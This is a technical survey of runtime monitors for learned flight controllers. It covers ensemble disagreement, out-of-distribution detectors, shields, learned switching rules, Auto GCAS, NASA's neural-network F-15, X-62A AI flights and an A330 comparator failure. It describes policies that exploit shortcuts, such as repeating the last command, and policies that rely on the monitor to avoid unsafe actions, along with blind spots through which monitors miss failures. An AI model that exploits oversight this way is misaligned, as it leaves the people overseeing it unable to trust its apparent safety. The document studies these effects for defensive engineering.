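Lee's tests did find a shared tendency among the policies to follow the last command sent to the drone or the drone's measured speed. The last command was normally one of each policy's inputs. The expert's commands change very little from one moment to the next, so a policy that ignores the camera and repeats the last command scores almost perfectly on the expert's recorded flights. The first policy Lee trained did this and failed all 60 of its missions. Later training produced the first successes, but most of the later policies still followed either the last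 command or the measured speed on the recorded flights.

The tendency to repeat the aircraft's last command would be a particular problem for a comparator. If two controllers both receive that command and tend to repeat it, they will agree even when neither is responding to the tree ahead. Measuring their disagreement on recorded flights wouldn't reveal the problem. Engineers can test for it by swapping one input at a time, as Lee did. Replacing the last command with one from another moment changed the first policy's output by a median of 0.85 m/s, while replacing the camera image changed it by 0.01 m/s.

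### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks, or parts of one network, trained to do the same job. Engineers treat wide disagreement among the members' outputs as a warning that the situation is unfamiliar, on the theory that training makes the members agree only where there was data.

Lee's drone had an ensemble of this kind. Five output heads on a shared image encoder each predicted how the encoded view would change, and a large spread among them made the drone slow down or brake to a hover. Sharing the encoder reduces computation, but if the encoder misses a branch, all five heads can make the same confident prediction. Of 36 traced missions, 27 ended in a crash, and the fallback was not active in the last second before any of the crashes.

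In the later trials, the fallback started in about a third of missions. Lee set its threshold from the highest spread seen on each calibration flight, which limits false interventions but may have made the fallback too insensitive to warn of a crash. Lee also used the spread to limit speed, but this limit intervened too much. It was active for an average of 18 seconds per mission and caused flights to run out of time, so Lee disabled it. A separate shield, which stored the locations of obstacles seen by the depth camera, did far more to prevent crashes than the ensemble did.

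In reinforcement learning, the members are often critics, networks that estimate the future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. With N critics and an average estimate μ, the disagreement is the variance:

(1/N) Σ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μ)²

If five critics estimate 90, 92, 93, 94 and 95, the variance is about 3. If they estimate 15, 40, 70, 92 and 110, it is about 1,200, which suggests that the training data contained little information about this state. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses this measure but cautions that it can't by itself distinguish ordinary randomness from a real change in conditions. Low variance also doesn't mean the aircraft is safe. If all five critics estimate 10, the variance is zero, but the estimates indicate that the aircraft is in trouble.

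Sedlmeier et al. (2020) noted in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* that an existing uncertainty-based detector worked only with methods that learn value estimates. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) compared three uncertainty methods in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and found that ensembles were best at recognising altered physics and corrupted images.

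*OOD-RL-Bench*, published by Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew in July 2026, is a stricter test than earlier ones. It compares eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander. Several detectors recognised corrupted observations well, but delayed observations and faults in how the craft responds to commands remained difficult to detect.

An ensemble can miss a fault when its score doesn't use the state that actually follows a command. In one version, each member predicts the next state from the present state and the command, and the score is the variance of those predictions. If an elevator loses half its effect, the aircraft may still be in a familiar state with a familiar command, so the members agree on a normal response that doesn't happen. A detector that compares the prediction with the actual response can catch this fault one step later.

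*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), by the same researchers, tested fifteen detectors, including ensemble methods, on six simulated tasks with ten separately trained policies per task. The tasks included the lunar lander, walking robots and a video game, but no aircraft. The researchers' new detector, which compares predicted with actual changes of state, had the best overall score and the lowest false-alarm rate. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the time steps after a fault, it still raised an alarm on 12.8% of normal steps. On an aircraft, that rate would mean almost eight minutes of alarms in every hour of normal operation. The ensemble methods raised false alarms more often.

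Computing time isn't the main obstacle. The new detector took 1.7 microseconds to score each step, and an ensemble of probabilistic prediction models took 222 microseconds. Even the ensemble would use only about 1% of a 20-millisecond control cycle, although a flight computer may be slower than the researchers' machine.

Mittag and colleagues also found a flaw in how people test detectors. Prediction errors often grow during an episode even without a fault, so a detector can appear to catch a fault that starts late when its output only reflects elapsed time. In their earlier study, correcting for this cut one detector's score from 0.90 to 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Older results without this correction may be too favourable.

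Like the input monitors described earlier, these detectors identify changes in conditions, not coming failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tries to predict failures in imitation-trained robots by combining a test for unfamiliar observations with a measure of uncertainty in the policy's actions. It measures that uncertainty with entropy instead of variance, because variance is large whenever the policy has two valid routes to choose from. Entropy is low when the policy's choices form two tight clusters, even if the clusters are far apart.

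### One simulator or two development teams

Five policies trained on one simulator with one reward are much less independent than two controllers from separate teams, although people often describe such an ensemble as a set of redundant controllers.

If the simulator makes the elevator 20% more effective than it really is, all five policies learn to command too little elevator. The states they meet in flight look ordinary, so the policies agree and are all wrong. A mistake in the reward has the same effect. If the reward has no penalty for going below a minimum height while avoiding traffic, all five may learn to dive under an intruder. An ensemble is more likely to help in conditions that the simulator leaves out, such as icing, because its members may respond differently.

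A second team with its own simulator and reward could expose either mistake, because its controller would pull harder or stay above the minimum height. This would not work if both teams took their elevator data from the same wind-tunnel test or worked from requirements that never mention a minimum height. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately but started from one specification, so their 1.8% comes from a fairly independent design. Policies that share a simulator and a reward have more in common than those programs did, so they probably share at least as many failures, but no one seems to have measured this for aircraft.

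Part of the measurement would take little simulator time. Suppose each policy fails in one encounter in 10,000 and shares 5% of its failures with the other. Two million simulated encounters would then produce about ten shared failures. If each encounter lasts a minute and runs at a thousand times real speed, one simulator would need about 33 hours. The simulator would serve as the trusted reference. It records every collision and every descent below the minimum height, whether or not the reward penalised it, so the test could expose a shared mistake in the reward. To find the elevator error, engineers would have to fly the policies in a different simulator with independent data, or on the aircraft.

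## Simulation trials of monitored reinforcement-learning flight controllers

In a simulator, researchers can fly the same policy through the same wind and traffic twice, once with the monitor on and once with it off. If the aircraft stays inside the safety envelope with the monitor off, any takeover in the other run was a false intervention. If the aircraft leaves the envelope with the monitor on, the monitor missed the failure or acted too late. This comparison is only practical in simulation because a flight test can't repeat a gust.

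In *Evaluating Runtime Monitoring for Reinforcement Learning-Based Flight Control*, a master's thesis from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, Zubyk (2026) examines a reinforcement-learning controller that flies simulated waypoint missions under a monitor that enforces formal design constraints. Zubyk assesses safety compliance, mission success and computing overhead in nominal and disturbed conditions. These aims conflict because a monitor that rejected every command could score perfectly on safety while the aircraft completed no missions, and one that simulated every recovery in detail might not finish within the control cycle. The disturbed conditions matter because a policy is more likely to need a monitor outside the conditions it was trained in.

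### An F-16 throttle policy with and without a shield

In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) trained a policy to hold a simulated F-16 at a commanded airspeed. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method that limits how far the policy can change in one update. The policy observes airspeed and engine power and sets the throttle ten times a second. The simulation keeps the aircraft in straight and level flight, so only two state variables change.

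Under the rule, airspeed must stay within 5% of the target for the last 10 seconds of a 60-second run. This is closer to a performance requirement than a safety envelope, since an F-16 flying 6% above its target speed is not normally in danger.

Beirami and Islam compared the policy alone with two shields, their term for filters that alter its commands. One only limits how fast the throttle can move and never tests the airspeed rule. The other uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a record of past prediction errors into a margin for future ones:

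1. Before the trial, the researchers fit a linear formula that predicts airspeed one step ahead.
2. They measure its errors on separate data and choose a margin that covers 70% of them.
3. During the run, the shield predicts the effect of possible throttle settings over six steps (0.6 seconds) and widens each prediction by the margin.
4. If some setting keeps the whole predicted range within the rule, the shield applies it. Otherwise, it applies the setting with the best worst case.

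The researchers trained the policy once, then made the tests progressively harder by tightening the rule and adding sensor noise, delays and a throttle limit. The hardest test also used a different aerodynamic model and changed the target speed during the run. The table shows how many of 20 runs met the rule.

| Test | Airspeed rule | Policy alone | Throttle-rate limit | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
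| Nominal | within 5% for 10 s | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mild | within 4% for 8 s | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate | within 3% for 6 s | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Strong | within 2% for 5 s | 12 | 15 | 19 |

The conformal shield clearly improved on the policy alone in the hardest test. Its lead over the simple rate limit is less certain, because a gap of four runs in 20 would arise by chance nearly one time in five if the two shields were equally good. Both shields also had the same average margin of compliance.

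The conformal guarantee doesn't explain the result, because it applies only when errors in flight follow the same pattern as the recorded ones. The researchers recorded errors in nominal conditions and then deliberately changed the conditions. A margin that covers 70% of errors is also a weak basis for a safety claim.

The shields made the aircraft slower to respond. When the target speed dropped from 500 to 450 feet per second in nominal conditions, the policy alone settled at the new speed in 2.3 seconds. It took 4.7 seconds with the rate limit and 6.3 seconds with the conformal shield. The policy alone met the rule in this test, so the conformal shield added four seconds through unnecessary intervention.

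A shield made a larger difference to Lee's imitation-trained drone, which had much more room to improve. Lee flew one version of the policy through the same 36 forest missions twice with the shield and twice without. The drone completed 7 and 6 missions without the shield, and 20 and 19 with it. Over all 180 missions, that version completed 94 with the shield, while no version had completed more than 38 without it. The shield's barrier rule was active for an average of 11.7 seconds on successful missions, which typically lasted about 83 seconds. The shield reduced the policy's failures but did not make it reliable, since the shielded drone still failed on 86 missions.

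### Learning when to open a parachute

Researchers can also use reinforcement learning to design the monitor. In the drone study by Lazarus and colleagues, a conventional autopilot flies and the learned component only controls when the parachute opens. The study therefore provides no evidence about monitoring a learned flight controller.

The drone had to stay inside a box-shaped geofence while flying a four-waypoint mission. The researchers set the random winds so that, with no monitor, the drone left the box on about a quarter of flights. For comparison, they used a rule that opens the parachute whenever the drone comes within a fixed distance of the edge, whether it is flying safely alongside the edge or heading straight for it.

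The learned switch also takes speed and wind into account. The simulator tracks more than 250 variables, but the switch uses nine: distance to the edge and speed in three directions each, wind in two directions, and whether the parachute is already open. It scores "continue" and "deploy" using a weighted sum of these variables for each, then takes the action with the higher score. Each action has nine weights, so engineers have 18 numbers to inspect. Lazarus and colleagues expected this simple function to be enough because predicting whether a drone is about to leave its box is much easier than flying the mission.

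Training nearly failed because opening the parachute is irreversible. Reinforcement learning normally explores by taking some actions at random, and one random "deploy" ends the mission. If the program acts at random on 1% of steps and half of those actions are "deploy", only about 7 flights in 1,000 would get through 1,000 steps without opening the parachute, so training would include very few successful missions. In the first attempts, the program opened the parachute on every flight. The researchers solved this by recording flights under the distance rule, fitting the program's initial weights to those records, and then training it by trial and error.

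With the penalties described earlier, deploying is worthwhile only if the chance of leaving the box exceeds the deployment penalty, α. Lazarus and colleagues varied α for the learned switch and the distance for the simple rule, and tested both in the same winds. At the same deployment rate, the learned switch kept the drone inside the box more often. The comparison covers one mission and one geofence, and the method doesn't guarantee that the drone stays inside.

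### A penalty large enough to rule out unsafe flight

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a way to train the switch while keeping a safety guarantee. At each step, the switch chooses between an untrusted controller and a backup, both of which are conventional. In the main tests, it earns a reward for every step on which it uses the untrusted controller.

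The guarantee comes from the size of the penalty for an unsafe state. If r_max is the largest reward available in one step, no run can earn more than r_max/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. Miller and colleagues set the reward in every unsafe state to

−r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

where n is the number of states in the model. Suppose the model is deterministic, so each choice leads to exactly one next state. A switching rule that depends only on the present state must then reach an unsafe state within n steps or not at all, because by then it has repeated a state and is going round in a loop. Discounting over fewer than n steps can't shrink the penalty enough for the rewards to outweigh it. Every unsafe rule therefore scores below zero. Safe rules score zero or more, because ordinary rewards are never negative. If the best rule scores at least zero, it is safe.

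The theorem applies to the best rule for a finite model from a given starting state, and training a neural network may not find that rule. The exact penalty is also impractical for large models. At the study's γ of 0.995, a model with a million states would need a penalty of about 10²¹⁷⁹, far above the limit of about 10³⁰⁸ in ordinary computer arithmetic.

Miller and colleagues replaced n with the number of steps in a training episode. For 400 steps and a maximum reward of 1, this gives a penalty of about 1,500, compared with a maximum total reward of 200. They tested the network after each of 20 rounds of training and kept the best version that had stayed safe, so the evidence that the finished networks are safe comes from those tests rather than from the theorem.

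### How cautious the standard rules are

Miller and colleagues also show that the recoverable-set rule can be needlessly cautious. It rejects any command that would take the aircraft where the backup can't recover it, even if the untrusted controller was about to return it to a recoverable state. In their smallest example, the untrusted controller alternates between two safe states, but the backup can recover from only one. The rule therefore never lets the untrusted controller act, even though that controller would have kept the aircraft safe.

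To use this extra freedom, the switch has to learn to predict what the untrusted controller will do next. Engineers then have to check the switch again whenever they retrain the controller, because the switch's predictions could be wrong for the new version.

In the trials, a vehicle must follow a leader without getting too close. In the aircraft version, the follower must hold a position behind and below the leader while avoiding the ground and buildings. The comparison rule calculates a set containing every state the follower could soon reach under the untrusted controller, and switches away from that controller if the set touches an unsafe region. The table gives the average share of time the untrusted controller was in use over 100 runs with randomised settings.

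| Scenario | Learned switch | Reachable-set rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Vehicle following a leader in a plane | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft in three dimensions | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers and an obstacle | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither the learned switch nor the standard rule had a safety failure in these runs. The learned switch intervened much less than the standard rule in three scenarios and more in the other two. A simpler method, which predicts with ordinary simulations instead of complete reachable sets, allowed more use of the untrusted controller than the learned switch did in the plane-following scenario without an obstacle, but it broke the safety rule in two of the three variations of the car scenario.

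The comparison is weaker evidence about provably safe rules than it appears from the table. The researchers could calculate the recoverable set only for the car, so in the other scenarios the reachable-set rule tested for unsafe states instead and had no guarantee either. In one variation of the car scenario, the recoverable-set version violated the safety requirement, although the researchers had proved that this cannot happen in a run that starts inside the set. The starting state may have been outside the set, or the program may not have matched the theory.

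The learned switch's clearest advantage was speed. In the aircraft scenario, it decided in less than 4 milliseconds, while the reachable-set rule took about 180 to 190 milliseconds and would miss a 20-millisecond control deadline. But the aircraft network has 644,611 parameters, which brings back the verification problem that Lazarus and colleagues avoided by using 18 weights.

### Policies that come to depend on the monitor

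A monitor that is active during training changes what the policy learns. Suppose the policy commands a steep dive and the monitor replaces it with a pull-up. The aircraft survives, the reward is good, and the training program may attribute that reward to the dive command. Training then does little to teach the policy to avoid dives, because the monitor stops them from being carried out. Preventing crashes during training can therefore make the policy less safe when it flies without the monitor.

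To detect this dependence, researchers can train some policies with the monitor and others without it, then test both with the monitor off. They need to repeat the training several times, because one lucky run can look like an effect of the monitor. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) aimed to provide a fairer standard for such comparisons. The study trained 880 agents and averaged the results for each combination over ten random seeds.

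*Learning When to Act* (2026) studies a policy that chooses both a command and how long to hold it. In the quadrotor simulation, removing the policy's monitor shortened the average time between commands from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds and tripled a measure of how far the drone's state strayed from its target, from 2.33 to 6.99. However, the researchers removed the monitor's takeovers and the training penalty for causing them together, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

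In another variant from the same study, the researchers fixed the time between commands for a simulated pendulum, and the monitor overrode the policy on 80.6% of steps. The system behaved like the conventional backup because the backup was usually in control. Good performance with the monitor on is therefore poor evidence that a policy has learned the task unless the researchers also report how often the monitor took over.

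A policy that relies on the monitor also makes it harder to show that the whole aircraft is safe. It gets the aircraft into unsafe conditions more often, so under the risk bound by Alves and colleagues, the monitor has to miss a smaller share of them to achieve the same level of safety.

Penalizing the policy for each takeover discourages commands that lead to one. Another remedy is to exclude commands the aircraft never carried out from the policy updates. The policy then gets no credit for a rescue, but it also doesn't learn that the rejected command was bad.

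### Handing control back to a policy with memory

A policy can also fail after a successful takeover. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied recurrent policies, which carry a memory from one step to the next. During a takeover, the policy keeps observing and updating its memory while the aircraft follows commands from another source, so when the policy regains control, its memory reflects a flight it did not direct.

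The trial used a simulated drone crossing a 20-metre square with ten moving intruders. The drone flies at a constant 1.5 m/s, and the policy controls only its rate of turn. The policy receives tracks of the three nearest intruders, which are often out of date or missing, and sees its destination for half a second at a time, with four-second gaps between sightings. A policy without memory reached the destination in about 10% of episodes with three intruders, while the recurrent policy, which has memory, learned to handle all ten.

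Conrad and colleagues ran each encounter twice from the same starting conditions, once with a takeover and once without. They counted a lost success when the uninterrupted drone reached its destination and the interrupted one did not. With takeovers at preset times, the standard recurrent policy lost 23% of missions this way. They excluded any pair with a collision during the takeover or within 1.5 seconds of its end, so that the supervisor's mistakes would not count against the policy.

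These figures probably overstate the harm. With ten intruders nearby, any change of path can turn a success into a failure or a failure into a success, and the measure counts only the lost successes. If a policy succeeds on 80% of flights and a takeover merely gives it a new set of encounters, 16% of pairs would still count as lost successes (0.8 × 0.2).

To separate the effect of memory from that of the changed path, the researchers put the memory from an interrupted flight into an uninterrupted one at the same position. Collisions after that point rose by 4.6%, so the altered memory caused some harm by itself. The altered memory can also have lasting effects, because a poor command changes the drone's next observations, which also enter its memory.

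One long takeover did more harm than several shorter ones. In one test, a single two-second takeover led to lost success in about 48% of pairs, compared with 30% for four half-second takeovers. The figure for three one-second takeovers was about 35%, even though they lasted longer in total. Normal control between takeovers may allow the memory to recover.

Erasing the memory when control returned made collisions more frequent, because it also removed useful information about traffic and the destination. It worked better to give the policy two more inputs, its last proposed command and a flag showing whether something had overridden it, and to include takeovers in training. The trials compared three network designs that differed in how these inputs affected the memory. Collisions after control returned fell from 15% of pairs to between 4% and 6%, and lost successes fell from 23% to between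 7% and 14%. The standard policy had also trained with takeovers, so the improvement did not come from that experience alone.

In a more realistic test, a supervisor took over when an intruder came within 2 metres and returned control once all intruders were more than 3 metres away. When the supervisor was more likely to intervene the closer an intruder came, the standard policy lost about 47% of missions, compared with 24% to 38% for the new designs. The drone had completed every one of these lost missions safely when flown without interruption, so in hindsight the interventions were unnecessary and caused the losses. When the supervisor always intervened at the set distance, one of the three new designs did little better than the standard policy.

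The experiment uses a simple two-dimensional model, but the mechanism applies to any monitor that returns control to a recurrent policy. The mechanism matters less for policies with a short, fixed record of past observations. The interceptor drone's policy uses three snapshots spanning one second, so soon after a takeover ends, its record no longer includes any observations from the takeover.

### A gust that carries the aircraft beyond the backup's limits

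Two other simulation studies address weaknesses in monitors. Neither study monitors a learned controller, so their relevance to reinforcement learning is inferred from how the monitors work.

Hofsäß and Holzapfel (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring of Flight Control with Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion*, consider what should happen when a disturbance pushes the aircraft outside the backup controller's envelope. A monitor that checks only the aircraft's state would switch to the backup in a condition the backup may not handle, even though the main controller is not at fault.

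The method monitors the main controller's output. Suppose the backup controller can handle up to 45 degrees of bank and a gust rolls the aircraft to 50 degrees. The main controller should keep control if it is already commanding a strong roll back towards level, but a command for more bank is evidence of a fault. The method uses barrier functions to convert the edge of the envelope into limits on the command.

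The method relates changes in the command to changes in the aircraft's motion instead of predicting the whole motion, so it depends less on a model of the aircraft. Hofsäß and Holzapfel validated it in a simulated case by analysing missed detections and false alarms. Because the method examines commands and not how the controller produced them, engineers could apply it to a policy that commands the control surfaces. However, neither controller has a proven recovery outside the backup's envelope.

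### Warning a test pilot before a limit

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) used conformal prediction to warn pilots testing an aircraft whose exact behaviour is unknown. In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each. A run is unsafe if sideways acceleration reaches 0.5g, and the warning must come at least a quarter of a second before that.

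The researchers simulated many versions of the aircraft until they had 50 unsafe runs. From the last three readings, the monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and tests whether it is closer to examples from unsafe runs or safe ones. The alarm threshold comes from ranking the scores of the unsafe examples. For N examples and a permitted miss rate ε, the method uses the score at position

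k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 examples and a permitted miss rate of 10%, k is 46. If future unsafe runs come from the same distribution as the examples, the monitor will on average miss no more than 10% of them. In tests on 500 runs with each of ten separately trained monitors, the average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit.

The guarantee depends on having enough unsafe examples. With 50, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a million would take about a million unsafe runs, which is feasible only in a simulator. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, since a monitor that always sounded the alarm would never miss. Feldman and colleagues measured false alarms separately and found that their method gave fewer than every alternative except a simple check of whether the predicted acceleration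 was near 0.5g. The more complicated method is therefore useful mainly where engineers can't write the safety limit as a formula.

### Comparing the trials

The table covers the trials that used reinforcement learning either to fly or to decide when to intervene.

| Trial | What the learned part does | False interventions | Failures with the monitor on | Lost performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beirami and Islam | Sets the throttle | Not counted | 1 of 20 runs in the hardest test | Settling time rises from 2.3 to 6.3 s |
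| Lazarus and colleagues | Opens the parachute | Adjustable through α | Fewer than the distance rule at the same deployment rate | Each deployment ends the mission |
| Miller and colleagues | Chooses the controller | Not counted | 0 of 100 aircraft runs | Backup flies 11% of the time |
| Conrad and colleagues | Steers around traffic | Present in every lost success | Excluded from the count | 23% of missions lost, or 7% with the best design |

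The trials can't be ranked because they use different tasks and count different things. Only two of the four monitor or interrupt a learned flight policy. One of those uses a rule about airspeed tracking. In the other, most takeovers happen at preset times rather than in response to danger.

The way researchers define a violation can also hide missed failures. *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026), which concerns a learned supervisor for a fixed-wing drone, defines its safety-violation fraction as the share of simulated time in which the runtime safety check is active, so a hazard the check doesn't cover isn't counted. Researchers can avoid this by scoring each run from the simulator's record of collisions and exceeded limits instead of the monitor's output.

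The number of runs in these trials is small for a safety claim. One failure in 20 runs is consistent with a true failure rate between about 0.1% and 25%, and no failures in 100 runs is consistent with a rate of up to about 3%. Larger trials are easy to run in a simulator, but they can't correct an error in the simulator's model, such as the missing wheel slip in the delivery-robot simulations by Jäger and colleagues.

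Simulation also can't show how often an aircraft will meet the simulated conditions. Without a shield, Beirami and Islam's policy failed in 8 of 20 runs in the hardest test. That would mean one failure every 250 flights if such conditions arise on one flight in 100, but one every 25,000 if they arise on one flight in 10,000. Engineers need records from real operations to know which figure is closer.

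## Flight tests and service experience

Aircraft have flown with runtime checks for decades, nearly always on human pilots and conventional flight computers. Auto GCAS, which can take control of an F-16 to keep it from hitting the ground, has the fullest record of any envelope monitor. The most instructive records of comparators are of failures, two on Airbus A330 airliners and one on an experimental F-16. Reinforcement-learning agents have also flown a full-size fighter, but officials have published little about how often the limits on them took effect.

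### How Auto GCAS decides to pull up

Flying a working aircraft into the ground is the most common cause of deaths and aircraft losses in fighters, according to AFRL, the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed Auto GCAS with Lockheed Martin to prevent such crashes. The system needs a GPS position and a digital map of terrain heights. During flight, it repeats these steps:

1. read the aircraft's position, speed and attitude;
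2. predict the path of a recovery that starts now, by simulating the backup manoeuvre;
3. look up the ground under and around that path;
4. test whether the path clears the highest of that ground by a set margin;
5. leave the pilot alone if it does, and otherwise fly the recovery.

The system tests the recovery path as well as the height, so it can wait until the last instant to act. This matters because fighter pilots sometimes fly toward the ground on purpose. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an early save during a steep strafing run, in which a pilot dives at a target to fire the gun.

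The pilot doesn't have to do anything to start a recovery but can override one, according to Defence Blog.

### A save over Arizona

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9g, and the F-16's turn became a dive. Hobbs and colleagues report that the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" just above 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000. The student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him to recover as the jet passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third radio call and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

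The intervention was correct, and an alarm alone would not have been enough because the pilot could not respond to it. Auto GCAS's developers considered 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment the earliest a recovery could begin without being a nuisance. The jet was losing at least 900 feet a second on average, so a recovery starting then would have only about 1,350 feet to spare.

### Ten pilots and nine aircraft

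According to Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, testing ended in autumn 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the system, and it made its fourth save that May.

Defence Blog reproduces a later Lockheed Martin count of 10 pilots and 9 F-16s. The numbers presumably differ because one jet had two people aboard. That count is several years old, so the total may have risen. The system is still in use. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician working on its components at a New Mexico base in March of that year.

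These results are good evidence that the monitor works when a human is flying, though human pilots rarely need it. In the 20 months to May 2016, 600 jets could have accumulated at most 1,000 aircraft-years. The system therefore made about one save per 250 aircraft-years, or somewhat more often because the fleet received it gradually.

The monitor had no failures in 1,670 test recoveries, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 560. At that rate, if a jet needs one rescue every 250 aircraft-years, the monitor would fail to save a jet about once in 140,000 aircraft-years. A learned controller might need rescuing much more often. If it flew 200 times a year and needed rescuing on one flight in 100, it would rely on the monitor twice a year, and the monitor could fail to save an aircraft once every 280 aircraft-years. Both estimates assume that the emergencies resemble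 the test dives, but a learned controller might get into trouble at speeds and attitudes that the test pilots never tried.

Auto GCAS protects only against terrain on its map, so it won't prevent a collision with another aircraft or a newly built mast. It also needs digital flight controls, which older F-16s lacked. AFRL dates its introduction on the F-35 to 2019. Asia Times reported about a year later that 92% of the F-35As in the US Air Force and Air National Guard had software capable of running it, but that it had not yet saved any of them. The number of saves doesn't show how often the system takes over unnecessarily or fails to prevent a crash, because it includes neither kind of error.

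### The limiter on NASA's neural-network F-15

In the 2000s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project added neural networks to a modified F-15. The networks learned in flight but did not use reinforcement learning. A reference model specified how the aircraft should respond to the pilot, and the networks adjusted their weights to reduce the difference between that response and the actual one. This gave them a target at every moment, which a reinforcement-learning program does not have.

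The networks could only add a correction to the conventional control laws. A safety monitor called a floating limiter checked each correction before the flight computers used it. The limiter allowed a narrow range around recent corrections, and that range could move only slowly. If a correction jumped outside the range, the limiter cut it back to the edge. If the correction stayed outside too long or passed a fixed outer limit, the system disconnected the networks and continued on the conventional laws.

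Suppose the range extends 2 degrees either side of the recent correction and can move by half a degree a second. If a fault suddenly produced a 10-degree command, the system would apply only about 2 degrees before disconnecting the networks. It would allow a correction that grew gradually to 10 degrees over 20 seconds, provided the correction stayed within the outer limit.

John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 on flights in which the flight computers simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the two moving halves of the horizontal tail. The networks generally improved the aircraft's pitch response. In roll, however, the pilots tended to set off an oscillation in which their corrections amplified the motion they were trying to stop.

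A limiter of this kind protects against sudden errors, but it doesn't check whether a smooth correction is helping. It would suit a policy that makes small adjustments to a conventional controller. A policy that commands the control surfaces directly has to move them quickly in normal flight, and limits wide enough to allow that would also allow many faults.

### Reinforcement-learning agents on the X-62A

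The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. DARPA (2023), the US military's advanced research agency, reported the first flights of AI agents on it, in its Air Combat Evolution programme. Three companies (EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI) and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied the agents. DARPA had planned to test them on smaller aircraft first, but using the X-62A let it skip that stage and save a year or more.

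Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents learned dogfighting by running "billions" of simulations, not by studying reports of human engagements. This is consistent with reinforcement learning, although each supplier may have combined it with other methods.

The programme tested the agents in simulation before flight, and Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the team wrote safety algorithms for them and added fail-safes. Two pilots in the cockpit monitored the systems and switched between agents. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the pilots could disengage the AI by means that did not depend on it. With these protections, the team sometimes revised flight-control software within a day, the kind of rapid change that runtime assurance is intended to make possible.

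The pilots of the AI-flown X-62A did not have to use the safety switch during its dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human, according to DVIDS. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) counts 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 flights before the dogfights began, so the total may be higher. 21 flights without a takeover are still consistent with pilots needing to take over on up to about 13% of flights.

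The absence of takeovers also doesn't show how often automatic limits changed the agents' commands. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense, the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. As with the simulated pendulum that was mostly under backup control, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the agents had learned to stay within those norms or the safety algorithms kept them there.

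DARPA's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said the purpose was to show that the team could test the agents safely in air combat. He declined to give the results of the dogfights, citing classification.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a more recent test on the X-62A, in which a barrier-function filter acted on a human pilot's commands. Details of this monitor have been published, but the test did not include a learned agent. Few details have been published about the monitors used when learned agents flew. A flight that used a learned agent with a documented monitor, and reported every change to the agent's commands, would be much better evidence about monitoring reinforcement learning.

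### Three flight computers lost at touchdown

The Airbus A330 has three primary flight-control computers. Each has a command channel (COM), which calculates orders for the control surfaces, and a monitor channel (MON), which calculates the same orders for comparison. If the two sets of orders differ by more than a threshold, the computer stops controlling the aircraft and another takes its place.

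On 14 June 2020, all three primary flight control computers on a China Airlines A330 stopped within seconds of its landing at Taipei Songshan. The aircraft was arriving from Shanghai in rain with a tailwind. Aviation Safety Network lists 87 people aboard. AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020* (2021) reproduces the Taiwanese investigators' findings and timeline.

| Local time | Event |
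|---|---|
| 17:44:37 | The captain asks for medium instead of low automatic braking because of the weather |
| 17:46:54 | The aircraft touches down at a ground speed of 147 knots, and the ground spoilers start to rise |
| about 17:46:57 | The flight recorder registers an automatic-brake fault |
| about 17:46:58 | It registers faults in all three primary computers, and the spoilers retract |
| 17:46:59 | The captain asks whether the automatic brakes are on, at 141 knots |
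| about 17:47:04 | The captain presses the brake pedals fully |
| about 17:47:08 | The captain asks the co-pilot to help brake, at 127 knots |
| 17:47:36 | The aircraft stops 30 feet from the end of the runway |

At touchdown, the computers change the rule that turns pedal movements into rudder orders, because the rudder is used differently on the ground. The pilot was moving the pedals and the two channels in each computer were not closely synchronised, so the channels' rudder orders differed by more than the threshold and the first computer shut itself down.

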